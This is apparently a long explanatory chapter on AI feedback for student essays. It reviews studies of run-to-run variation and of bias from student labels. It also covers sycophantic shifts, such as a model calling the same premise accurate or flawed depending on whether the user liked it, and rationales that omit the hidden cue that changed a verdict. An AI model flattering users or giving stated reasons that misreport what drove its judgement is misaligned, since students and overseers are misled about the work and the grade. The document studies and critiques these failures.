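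Counting each criticism separately shows more clearly how much feedback varies between runs. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells security software, ran several models five times on the same code-review tasks. The models found 158 flaws that the company's scanner also reports, and 134 of these (84.8%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that the scanner doesn't report, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. These 161 findings may be false alarms or real flaws that the scanner misses.

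If Nadia submits her paragraph twice, she will probably get the same score or a neighbouring one, with a partly different list of advice. A criticism that appears every time is unlikely to be the result of random sampling, but it may still be wrong, because a bias from the model's training would also appear every time. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, averaging more runs reduced the noise but left the model just as poor at identifying papers that deserved rejection. Asking a different model may not help much either, because Kim and colleagues' three AI reviewers tended to raise overlapping criticisms of the same paper, which they list as a weakness.

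Asking again in a new conversation is a real rerun, but if she replies "Are you sure?" in the same one, the model's first answer and her doubt become part of the prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested such replies on factual questions. GPT-4 changed its first answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 changed it 86% of the time, and changes from right to wrong were more common than the reverse. Both models are long out of date, but replying in the same conversation still changes the prompt.

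### The same essay, another student

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) write feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half the essays were about community service and half were about a landform on Mars. The prompt asked for comments that would "best address the student's needs". The researchers then added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class", and generated the feedback again.

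For each description, they listed the 20 words that most distinguished its feedback from feedback given with a contrasting description, such as "White", or with no description. For Black students, the list included "great", "excellent" and "powerful", while "unclear", "evidence" and "grammar" became rarer. The table shows the share of feedback words that came from each list, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic.

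| Description of the student | Share without the description | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Below the class standard | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the same essays drew more praise and less constructive criticism when the prompt described the student as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. When it described a low achiever, the essays drew less praise and more criticism, given as short corrections in a disapproving tone. One comment to a student described as a girl began "I love your confidence", while comments to students described as boys more often discussed evidence and reasoning.

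The percentages measure vocabulary, so the conclusion about praise depends on how the researchers read the word lists and sample comments. They also chose the words from the same feedback in which they then counted them, which guaranteed some increase. And a prompt that mentions the student's needs encourages a model to use any details it is given about the student. When the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. All four models are now old, though the researchers doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem.

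Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, ran two experiments on gender, also with 600 school essays. In one, they swapped gendered words inside the essay, turning "he" into "she" or "cowboys" into "cowgirls", or the reverse. In the other, they left the essay unchanged and told the model that it came from John at an all-boys school or Emily at an all-girls school. They turned each piece of feedback into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured how far apart the two groups of feedback were. The table gives the effect sizes, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

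| Model | Male words in the essay made female | John or Emily in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Changing female words to male ones had no clear effect in any model. Rerunning the unchanged essays made almost no difference, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

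A distance between embeddings doesn't show whether the feedback got worse. Some of the distance may come from harmless repetition. If the essay now mentions cowgirls, a comment on it will too, and feedback to Emily may use her name. When the words are swapped inside the essay, repetition can't explain all of the distance, because it should appear in both directions of the swap.

Du and colleagues therefore also read the texts. They report that female cues drew warmer but more directive comments, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while male cues drew phrases like "You could". The differences in the counts are modest. In GPT-4o mini's feedback, their measure of language that supports the student's independence was 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for a student of unstated gender. The counts also came from 50 samples taken from groups that already looked different, which would exaggerate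 any contrast.

Other labels have had effects ranging from none to noticeable. Alharbi found that the authors' apparent institution made no difference to error detection. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini agreed 0.67% more with a text attributed to "a person" than with the same text with no author given. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labeling a text as the model's own work had a larger effect, raising average scores from about 4.5 to 4.9, whoever had written the text.

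### What the user says about the work

A student who asks for feedback usually reveals that she wrote the work, and often what she thinks of it. A model shows *sycophancy* when it tends to fit its answers to the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy in feedback on maths solutions, arguments and poems from five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They first asked for comments on a text without giving an opinion. Then they asked again, adding "I really like the argument", "I really dislike the argument", "I wrote the argument" or "I did not write the argument". GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the first.

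Let $P_{\text{like}}$ be the share of texts that got a more positive comment when the user liked or had written them, and $P_{\text{dislike}}$ the share when the user disliked or had not written them. The measure of sycophancy is

$$S = P_{\text{like}} - P_{\text{dislike}}.$$

If 80% of comments become more positive after "I really like" and 15% do after "I really dislike" (invented figures), then $S = 0.80 - 0.15 = 0.65$. A model that ignored the opinion would score about 0. All five models gave more positive feedback on texts that the user liked or had written.

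One example used an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight mixes all visible colours. Claude 2 called this premise accurate when the user said they liked the argument. When the user said they disliked the same argument, it called the premise flawed and denied that sunlight is a true mix.

Sharma and colleagues trace part of the problem to training. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and in the ratings the researchers studied, people somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's views.

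Newer models still have the tendency, although most recent measurements use tasks other than feedback on a draft. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested an answer that differed from the model's own. Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78% of the time. When the prompt presented the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected many that would have corrected its mistakes.

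If Nadia objects that a comment overlooked one of her sentences, the model should look again. But instructions against sycophancy made the models in Shapira and colleagues' study less responsive to reliable sources as well as to the user. The models also followed the user about as often when the prompt said that only a private grader would see the answer. This suggests they treat an unsupported opinion as evidence, at least on factual questions.

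Excessive praise may be a greater risk in feedback on essays than on questions with a known answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found it in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to users' moral reasoning but in only 1.3% on economics questions with a known answer. GPT-5.4's rate on moral reasoning was 53.9%. Most of the praise was for the user's answer rather than for the user, so it overstated the quality of the work.

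Small changes in wording also affect whether a model agrees with the user. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. The models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" about 27 percentage points more often than with "Luna is the better choice, right?". Many recent models tend not to agree with the "right?" wording. Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed with it 32 points less often than with a neutral question. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than with the neutral question.

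A model's resistance to one phrase is therefore poor evidence that it has stopped following the user's view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend since 2024, and every model it tested gave users more points in favour of their view than against it. Neither study used essays, but a student who wants a frank answer has some reason to ask "What is the weakest part of this paragraph?" and leave out her own opinion.

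### When adapting to the reader is good teaching

Feedback should change with some facts about the student. A child learning English needs shorter sentences than a fluent reader, and the composition instructor in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* commented differently on the work of strong and weak students. Tan and colleagues accept this, but they object to adaptation that follows stereotypes and that neither the teacher nor the student can see.

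Tests can reasonably separate how a comment is worded from what it claims about the work, and those that mix the two give misleading results. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote people's replies to users in a more receptive style without changing their conclusions, so a statement like "You're in the wrong" stayed in. The rewrites scored as substantially more sycophantic on existing measures, although they contained just as much disagreement with the user.

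Here is how a test could score the two apart, with invented comments. The program gives Nadia's paragraph a 3 each time. Without any description of her, it comments:

> You state the parents' view but give no reason against it. One reason would bring you to level 4.

Told that she is learning English, it comments:

> You tell us what some parents think and then write, "They are wrong," but you don't say why. Giving one reason would bring you to level 4.

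Told that she is unmotivated, it comments:

> I love how you bring in the parents! Your argument is really convincing. Just check the spelling of "maths".

The tester lists the claims in each comment, and measures the style separately, here by sentence length.

| | No description | Learning English | Unmotivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| She includes the parents' view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She gives no reason against it | Yes | Yes | – |
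| One reason would bring level 4 | Yes | Yes | – |
| Her argument is convincing | – | – | Yes |
| The spelling of "maths" needs checking | – | – | Yes |
| Words per sentence | 9.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

If $K_0$ is the set of claims in the first comment and $K_1$ the set in another, the change in claims is

$$1 - \frac{|K_0 \cap K_1|}{|K_0 \cup K_1|}.$$

For the English learner the change is $1 - 3/3 = 0$, because all three claims appear in both comments. For the unmotivated student it is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$, because only one of five distinct claims appears in both. An embedding might place both adapted comments away from the original, since the style changed by a similar amount in each. The score was 3 every time, so only the list of claims distinguishes the helpful adaptation from the harmful one. A real test would average over many essays and subtract the change found between reruns with nothing changed.

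It isn't always clear which differences in feedback are fair. Herklotz and colleagues found comments that opened with "Good work" on answers that were not correct, and a beginner could easily take that for the verdict. A teacher may also leave out a fault on purpose so that a struggling writer can work on one thing at a time. Whether that is fair depends on the reason. A student's known difficulty with English is a reason to explain a grammar rule, but a student's ethnicity is not. Yet in Tan and colleagues' experiment, the label "Hispanic" drew many of the same language corrections as "English language learner". Even for actual learners, those corrections replaced comments on argument and evidence.

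Splitting the task in two can limit the problem. The program first judges the essay against the rubric without any information about the student. A second prompt then contains the finished list of claims and a description of the reader, and allows changes to the wording but not to the claims. The essay can still reveal something about its author, as the swapped words in Du and colleagues' study did.

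### What one comment cannot show

Nadia can't detect any of this from her comment alone, because she would have to compare it with one she never sees. A good argument in the comment doesn't help. Claude 2 argued both for and against the explanation of sunlight, and a reader who didn't know the physics could have found either argument convincing.

An irrelevant cue may influence feedback on an essay without producing a false sentence. Most paragraphs have real strengths and real faults, so a model can support a kind comment or a harsh one with accurate quotations. The comment may not mention the cue that led the model to choose one over the other. Researchers also study this problem by hiding cues in prompts.

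She could resubmit the paragraph under another name, but one pair of results would settle little. Suppose that scores on the same paragraph vary between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5, and that the name shifts the average by 0.2 (both figures invented). If she runs each version $n$ times, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

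With one run of each, that is about 0.7, more than three times the size of the effect. She would need 50 runs of each version to reduce it to 0.1, half the size of the effect, and the result would apply only to this paragraph. A school or a developer can run such a test on hundreds of essays.

A teacher who checks comments one at a time before passing them on could approve every one and still, like the student, not notice that the girls were getting more praise and less criticism than the boys. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 comments that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 had drafted for 117 teachers. The teachers passed on 77.8% of the comments unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited any, though many of the drafts may have been good already.

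## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the verdict?

Nadia's comment justifies the 3, but the program may have based that score on something else, such as the paragraph's length.

Sarkar argues that asking a model to explain its score will not show whether the stated reasons produced it. The request only starts another run of the model, which generates a likely reply without looking up the parameters or activations that led to the score. Asking for the score and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but the model still produces both by next-token prediction. Sarkar calls such texts *exoplanations*, because they look like explanations of an output but come from outside the process that produced it.

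Treating a model's stated reasons as explanations can do harm. Lawyers in New York submitted a legal brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the reply was yes. Sarkar proposes that a program should warn users that it cannot explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

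Sarkar is right about how the text is produced, but text produced that way can still be accurate. The same parameters produce the score and the comment, so if a reason missing from the work makes a score of 3 more likely, it may also make a comment about the missing reason more likely. Within a single run, later tokens also depend on activations already computed for earlier ones. People, too, give reasons without observing what caused their judgements. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often a model's stated reasons are accurate.

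### Deleting the cited passage

If a score depends on a passage, deleting the passage should change the score. A tester could delete "They are wrong" from Nadia's paragraph and have the model score it again. Since any deletion also shortens the paragraph, the tester should then delete a different sentence of about the same length from the original paragraph and compare the two changes in score.

This test works badly when the stated reason is that something is missing. Without "They are wrong", the paragraph still states the parents' view and gives no reason against it, so an accurate marker would give it a 3 again. The test would then count a faithful comment as unfaithful. Adding the missing reason would be a better edit.

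In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) ran a deletion test on transcripts of primary-school maths lessons. Language models rated the quality of the teachers' spoken feedback to their pupils from 1 to 7. Some were small models, such as BERT, that the researchers had trained on expert ratings. The others were large models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, that received instructions and a few examples.

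For the trained scorers, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each sentence contributes to a score by comparing results with and without it. For the large models, they used a separate prompt to ask for the numbers of the ten most influential sentences. These "rationales" were only lists, and they came from a different run than the score. The researchers deleted the ten listed sentences one by one, rescoring the transcript each time. The table gives the total fall in the score, with a minus sign for a rise.

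| Scorer | Who or what chose the sentences | Ten chosen sentences deleted | Ten random sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.03 | 0.02 |

These figures don't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the models' own lists. Qwen3 235B's own list produced the largest change, and the average change was about 0.18 points for the eight trained scorers and about 0.17 for the nine large models.

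Swapping the lists gives better evidence. When the researchers deleted the sentences that SHAP had picked for the trained scorers, Qwen3 235B's score changed by 1.3 to 1.4 points, compared with 0.39 when they deleted the sentences on its own list. Its list had evidently missed sentences that mattered more. But two of the three SHAP lists moved Llama 3.1 8B's score less than its own list did. The total change can also understate the sentences' influence, since the effects of a sentence that raises the score and one that lowers it cancel out.

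The best of the trained scorers was off by 0.96 points on average, the same as guessing the median rating every time. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of its scores would give a teacher little information about the lesson.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that deletion tests are unsuitable for explanations that models write of their own answers. One reason is that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run proves little. Bueno and colleagues add that deleting sentences breaks up a conversation, which may affect large models more than the small trained ones.

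### Hiding a cue in the prompt

In another test, researchers add something irrelevant to the prompt, check whether it changes the verdict, and read the rationale to see whether it mentions the addition. For example, Nadia's paragraph might get a 3 from the ordinary prompt and a 2 when the prompt also contains the line "Earlier score: 2". If both comments mention only the missing reason, the second omits the line that changed the score.

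An earlier score is a realistic cue to test, because a feedback tool may keep it when a student resubmits. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a way to isolate the cue's effect on scores from 0 to 5. One prompt only identifies the work as a revision. Another also includes an attempt number and a randomly chosen earlier score below the pass mark. Comparing the resulting scores separates the effect of these added details from that of the word "revision".

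An early and influential test, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), used hidden cues to bias models' answers, and the models' written reasoning rationalised the biased answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering also followed hidden hints without acknowledging them.

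*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to models acting as judges. Six models, all old by now, chose the better of two answers to a factual question or the better of two stories, and gave a short reason. The researchers labelled each text, for example "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", and then swapped the labels. The shift in the table is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the first text.

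| Labels | Texts | Judge | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Stories | Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Factual answers | Qwen3 235B | 3 | 46% |
| Male or female author | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 0% |

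Across all labels and models, about 10% of the reasons for factual answers and 2% of those for stories mentioned the label. These averages overstate the problem, because some labels hardly affected the verdicts and a faithful reason would leave them out. But GPT-4o never mentioned the dates, even though swapping them shifted its choices by 30 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports similar omissions by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

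Qwen3 235B made the opposite error with ethnicity. Nearly half the reasons it gave mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels made almost no difference to its choices. So a rationale that mentions an influence isn't necessarily faithful either.

### Predicting the next score

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hidden cues are becoming less informative as tests of explanations, because newer models follow them less often. If a model ignores a cue, there is no influence for its explanation to mention, and the explanation may still be wrong about everything else. Newer models still follow some cues, such as the user's opinion.

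Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model. If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Nadia's teacher could try this with the original paragraph, its score of 3 and some edited copies. She predicts each copy's score before reading the comment and again afterward. If the comment is that the paragraph scored 3 because it lacked a reason, she should then predict a 4 for a copy that adds one and a 3 for a copy that only changes "maths" to "math". The program then scores the copies to check her predictions.

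Let $A_0$ be the share of correct predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the share with it. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is the part of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If the teacher gets 80% right without the comments and 85% with them (invented figures), the gain is $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative value means the comments misled her.

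The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions. Every tested model's explanations made the predictions more accurate. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

Any sensible explanation might help a little, whichever model wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the best Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the replacements. The models' own explanations also did better in the other families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

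A model's explanations contained some information about its behaviour that other models' explanations lacked, which counts against the strongest reading of Sarkar's argument. However, roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. The advantage also doesn't show that a model observes its own computation, since its explanations and later answers could both reflect the same general tendencies.

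Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

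None of the questions involved marking essays. The average gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes, so a figure from one task may not apply to feedback. Essays would also need carefully chosen edits, because the questions differed in only one or two listed facts, such as a patient's age.

In a related test, the model predicts which edits would be enough to change its own verdict. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checks whether such edits do change the verdict and measures how small they are. For Nadia, the program might propose adding one reason to reach level 4. A tester would add it and have the program score the paragraph in a new conversation. The size of the edit matters because rewriting the whole paragraph might also earn a 4, but would give her little idea of why the first version scored lower.

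### Which came first, the score or the comment?

In *FeedEval*, Chu and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, to score essays and write feedback. The models scored consistently worse when they wrote the feedback first, so the researchers had them give the score first.

When the program picks the score before any of the feedback is written, the feedback cannot have caused the score. Rewriting or deleting the feedback would not change the score.

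However, the models marked several qualities of each essay in turn, such as content and word choice, giving a score and then feedback for each, so feedback on one quality could influence the score for the next. Training on feedback also affected the scores, because it changed the parameters that the model uses for scoring. Llama 3 8B's average agreement with human markers was 0.53 after training on scores alone and 0.58 after training on scores with selected feedback, where 1 is perfect agreement.

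GPT-5.1 wrote the training feedback after receiving the human marker's score and the rubric's description of that score. The small models therefore learned from examples in which the reasons were written to fit an existing verdict.

The words of a comment written after the score can't have produced the score, but the comment may still be accurate. The missing reason could have led to both the score of 3 and the comment, just as a person can correctly report a reason after making a decision.

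Writing the comment first allows it to influence the score, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A tester could check by replacing the comment before the model generates the score. Suppose the new comment falsely credits Nadia with a good reason against the parents' view. If the score stays at 3, the original comment probably had little effect. If it rises to 4, the model relies on the comment, even when the comment is wrong.

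The visible order can also mislead, because a score at the top of the reply may come after long reasoning about the essay that the student never sees. By contrast, Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt for their older judges listed the choice before the reason, which may partly explain why so few reasons mentioned the labels.

A prompt can contain a score before the model writes anything. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 health research papers on a scale from 1 to 4. When the prompt included the score that specialists had given, Llama 3.1 405B matched it 84% of the time, up from 64%. When the researchers tried every possible score, the final score equalled the supplied one only 32% of the time, so the models did not simply copy it.

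The reviews changed along with the scores. The researchers examined reviews by Llama 3.1 8B whose original scores were too low. Where the score supplied in the prompt corrected this, the balance of positive over negative statements typically rose by 0.125, compared with 0.022 where the score stayed too low. This doesn't show whether the new wording changed the score or the score changed the wording, but a number in the prompt affected both, although the paper was the same.

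When the models lowered a score that had been too high, their reviews still covered few of the weaknesses that the specialists had named. Coverage was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is complete, compared with 0.20 for reviews whose scores stayed too high. An author could therefore get the right score with a rationale that missed most of the specialists' reasons for it.

### Separate reasons for one general impression

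Nadia's teacher may use a rubric with several lines, and the program may return a separate reason for each, but the scores may not be fully independent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that when a model scores different qualities in one reply, the scores reflect a common impression, known as the halo effect. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the effect. Part of Nadia's 3 for opposing views might therefore reflect the program's impression of her whole essay, even though the comment mentions only the parents.

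Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for the same problem inside 25 small models. They took good answers from an English test for Taiwanese college students and had another model worsen them in one respect at a time, such as grammar. They then averaged the difference in activations between the good answers and those with worse grammar to get a "grammar direction", and found a "vocabulary direction" the same way.

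They then pushed a model's activations along one of these directions while it scored an answer with bad grammar. If grammar had its own influence on the score, the grammar push should have had a clearly larger effect than the vocabulary push, but the difference was only about 2% of the effect. In these models, a comment that attributed a low score to grammar could therefore be correct about the writing even if grammar had no separate influence on the score. The models were not trained to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to the programs students use.

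### Are human graders any better?

People often can't report accurately what drove their judgements, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) looked for this problem in 400 grading records in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*. Ten tutors marked 100 stories by secondary school students on ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence for each. The researchers conclude that the criteria are central to the scores, but that the cited passages may mainly be justifications added afterward.

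Their method can't support the claim about passages. For each criterion, let $m$ be the marks that the tutor gave, $M$ the maximum and $n$ the number of passages cited. The researchers calculate how well the passages support the mark as

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m}{M}.$$

The fraction $m/M$ is the same for every passage, so the average is always $m/M$. If a tutor gives 3 marks out of 4 for description and cites four passages, $p$ is 0.75 and stays at 0.75 when three of the passages are deleted. It drops to 0 when the last one is deleted, because the researchers define it as 0 when no passage is left. The result would be the same whether the tutors had relied heavily on the passages or chosen them at random.

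The finding about criteria also follows partly from the method. The researchers reconstruct each total as a weighted sum over the criteria, so removing a criterion removes its share. They first sorted some of the criteria into important and unimportant groups by how much their removal lowered this sum. They then removed the same criteria again and found drops of about 25% for the important group and under 1% for the unimportant one. These drops confirm the sorting, but they aren't independent evidence of how the tutors decided.

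The number of passages cited for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in the tutors' actual total scores. This is weak evidence against the passages being the reasons for the scores, because a count ignores what the passages contain. One passage that ruins the plot may affect the score more than five cited for punctuation.

A proper test would have tutors mark stories with the cited passages changed. Talsania and colleagues kept the scores fixed and acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify what caused the tutors' decisions. The case for doubting the reasons people give therefore rests on the older psychological research. If that research applies to marking, tutors' comments are a poor standard for judging whether a model's comments are faithful.

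### Reasons that resemble a teacher's

In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven models score 30 emails by American college students learning Chinese. They converted each model's reasons and one human rater's reasons into embeddings and measured their similarity, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

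Hua and colleagues report that similarity was consistently higher when the model and the rater gave the same score, but for six of the seven models, their figures show higher average similarity when the scores differed by one point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 0.57 for matching scores and 0.62 for scores one point apart. The groups were small, and one contained a single email, so the differences may be due to chance.

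Even a clear result would not have measured faithfulness. High similarity means that a model writes what a human rater would write about the email, which is at most a sign of plausibility. The model may have based its score on something else, and so may the rater. If a program marked Nadia down for the length of her paragraph and said so, its rationale would be faithful but very different from her teacher's. A false claim that the missing reason had lowered her score would be much more similar to the teacher's rationale.

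### A draft and an appeal

Faithfulness matters little for advice on a draft. Nadia can check the comment against her paragraph and the rubric, and use it if she agrees with it. If the program really based its score on length, adding a good reason will still improve her argument, though it may not raise her score as much as she expects.

Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict matters much more when a student appeals against a grade. She relies on the rationale to decide what to challenge, so an unfaithful one directs her appeal to the wrong issue. She might argue that she did answer the parents, when in fact an earlier score in the prompt had lowered her grade. For serious automated decisions, EU law also requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied.

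An average result for a model can't show that a particular rationale is faithful. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure. The school or examination board needs evidence about the individual grade. It should keep the complete prompt, including any earlier scores, and record the model's version, the settings and whether the score or the comment came first. It can then rerun the grading several times with and without a suspected cue, and edit the passages the rationale cites to see whether the grade changes.

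This may no longer be possible by the time of the appeal. During the research for *LLM Judges as Raters*, a provider withdrew access to one of the model versions being tested. In another case, an upgrade within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. If the original version is gone, a new human marker can still decide whether the grade was right, but may be unable to find out why the program gave it.

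## Can another language model judge the feedback?

Rating feedback by hand is slow. The three teachers who compared 450 pairs of comments for Chu and colleagues first needed two rounds of practice, and whenever a developer changes a feedback program, somebody has to read a new set of comments. An LLM judge is much cheaper. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the cost at about $0.12 for GPT-5.5 to check one piece of essay feedback against 166 yes-or-no items.

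Older automatic measures cost even less, but they work poorly on open-ended comments. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference text. "You never say why the parents are wrong" and "Add a reason against the objection" are nearly the same advice to Nadia in different words. "Add a reason for the objection" shares almost all its words with the second comment but has the opposite meaning.

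Researchers have used BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, to check feedback against the rubric's description of the essay's score. Jin and colleagues tested this by swapping in feedback written for another essay with a neighbouring score. BERTScore rated the right feedback above the swapped feedback in 40 of 78 pairs, about what chance would give, because the comparison leaves out the essay. An LLM judge that read the essay got all 88 of its pairs right.

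A judge's prompt usually contains the assignment, the student's work, the feedback and a second rubric, which describes good feedback rather than good essays. The judge gives a score, answers yes or no to each rubric item, or chooses the better of two comments. Choices between two texts can depend on which comes first. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which GPT-4 and four other models, all now old, chose between descriptions of products, papers and films. In the median run, order alone decided 40% of the choices. A tester should therefore show each pair in both orders.

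### Agreement with three teachers

Chu and colleagues compared their trained judges with two much larger models that received only a prompt. GPT-5.1 wrote all the comments. The teachers chose the more specific, more helpful or more valid comment in each pair, and the table shows how often each judge made the same choice.

| Judge | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, best prompt | 75.1% | 61.5% | 68.2% |
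| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best prompt | 78.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3B, trained for the task | 82.0% | 86.4% | 83.5% |

Percentages like these can flatter a judge, because two raters who both favour one answer will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If two raters each pick the first comment 90% of the time, chance alone gives 82% agreement, so observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. The trained judge's kappas were 0.52 for specificity, 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.59 for validity, which researchers usually call moderate to substantial.

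Chu and colleagues don't report a kappa for GPT-5.1, but their accuracy and F1 figures imply one of about 0.1 for helpfulness. The figures also imply that the teachers chose one of the two possible answers in just over 70% of the helpfulness pairs. A judge that always gave that answer would have agreed with the teachers more often than either large model did.

The small judge had an advantage because it was trained on about 14,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness, while GPT-5.1 received at most three examples. Newer models may need less help. The teachers also worked from definitions that matched the judges' training. One question about validity was how accurately the feedback used expressions from the rubric, and agreement on that question is weak evidence of whether a comment is right about the essay.

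### Small models in place of students

Chu and colleagues also tested whether feedback that their judges rated highly led to better revisions. GPT-5.1 wrote eight versions of the feedback on each quality of an essay, and the researchers kept those their judges rated highest and lowest. Two very small models, Llama 3 1B and Qwen2 1.5B, then revised the essays, and a larger model scored the revisions.

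Highly rated feedback produced larger gains, except on organisation, where the difference was marginal. When GPT-5.1 selected the best and worst feedback instead, the feedback it chose as best did not consistently lead to larger gains. The three teachers compared 300 pairs of essays revised by Qwen2 1.5B and preferred the version based on highly rated feedback 70.3% of the time.

The researchers chose small models because, like learners, they write poorly and have room to improve. But a small model doesn't have the same difficulties as a fourteen-year-old. It can generate a reason as soon as it is told to add one, whereas Nadia may think she has already given one, or may be too discouraged to try. The model also learns nothing from the revision that it could use in its next essay. The experiment compared the best of eight comments with the worst, so it probably overstates the difference that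 choosing better feedback would usually make. Chu and colleagues accept that only a test with real students can show whether the feedback works.

### Do judges favour feedback written by models?

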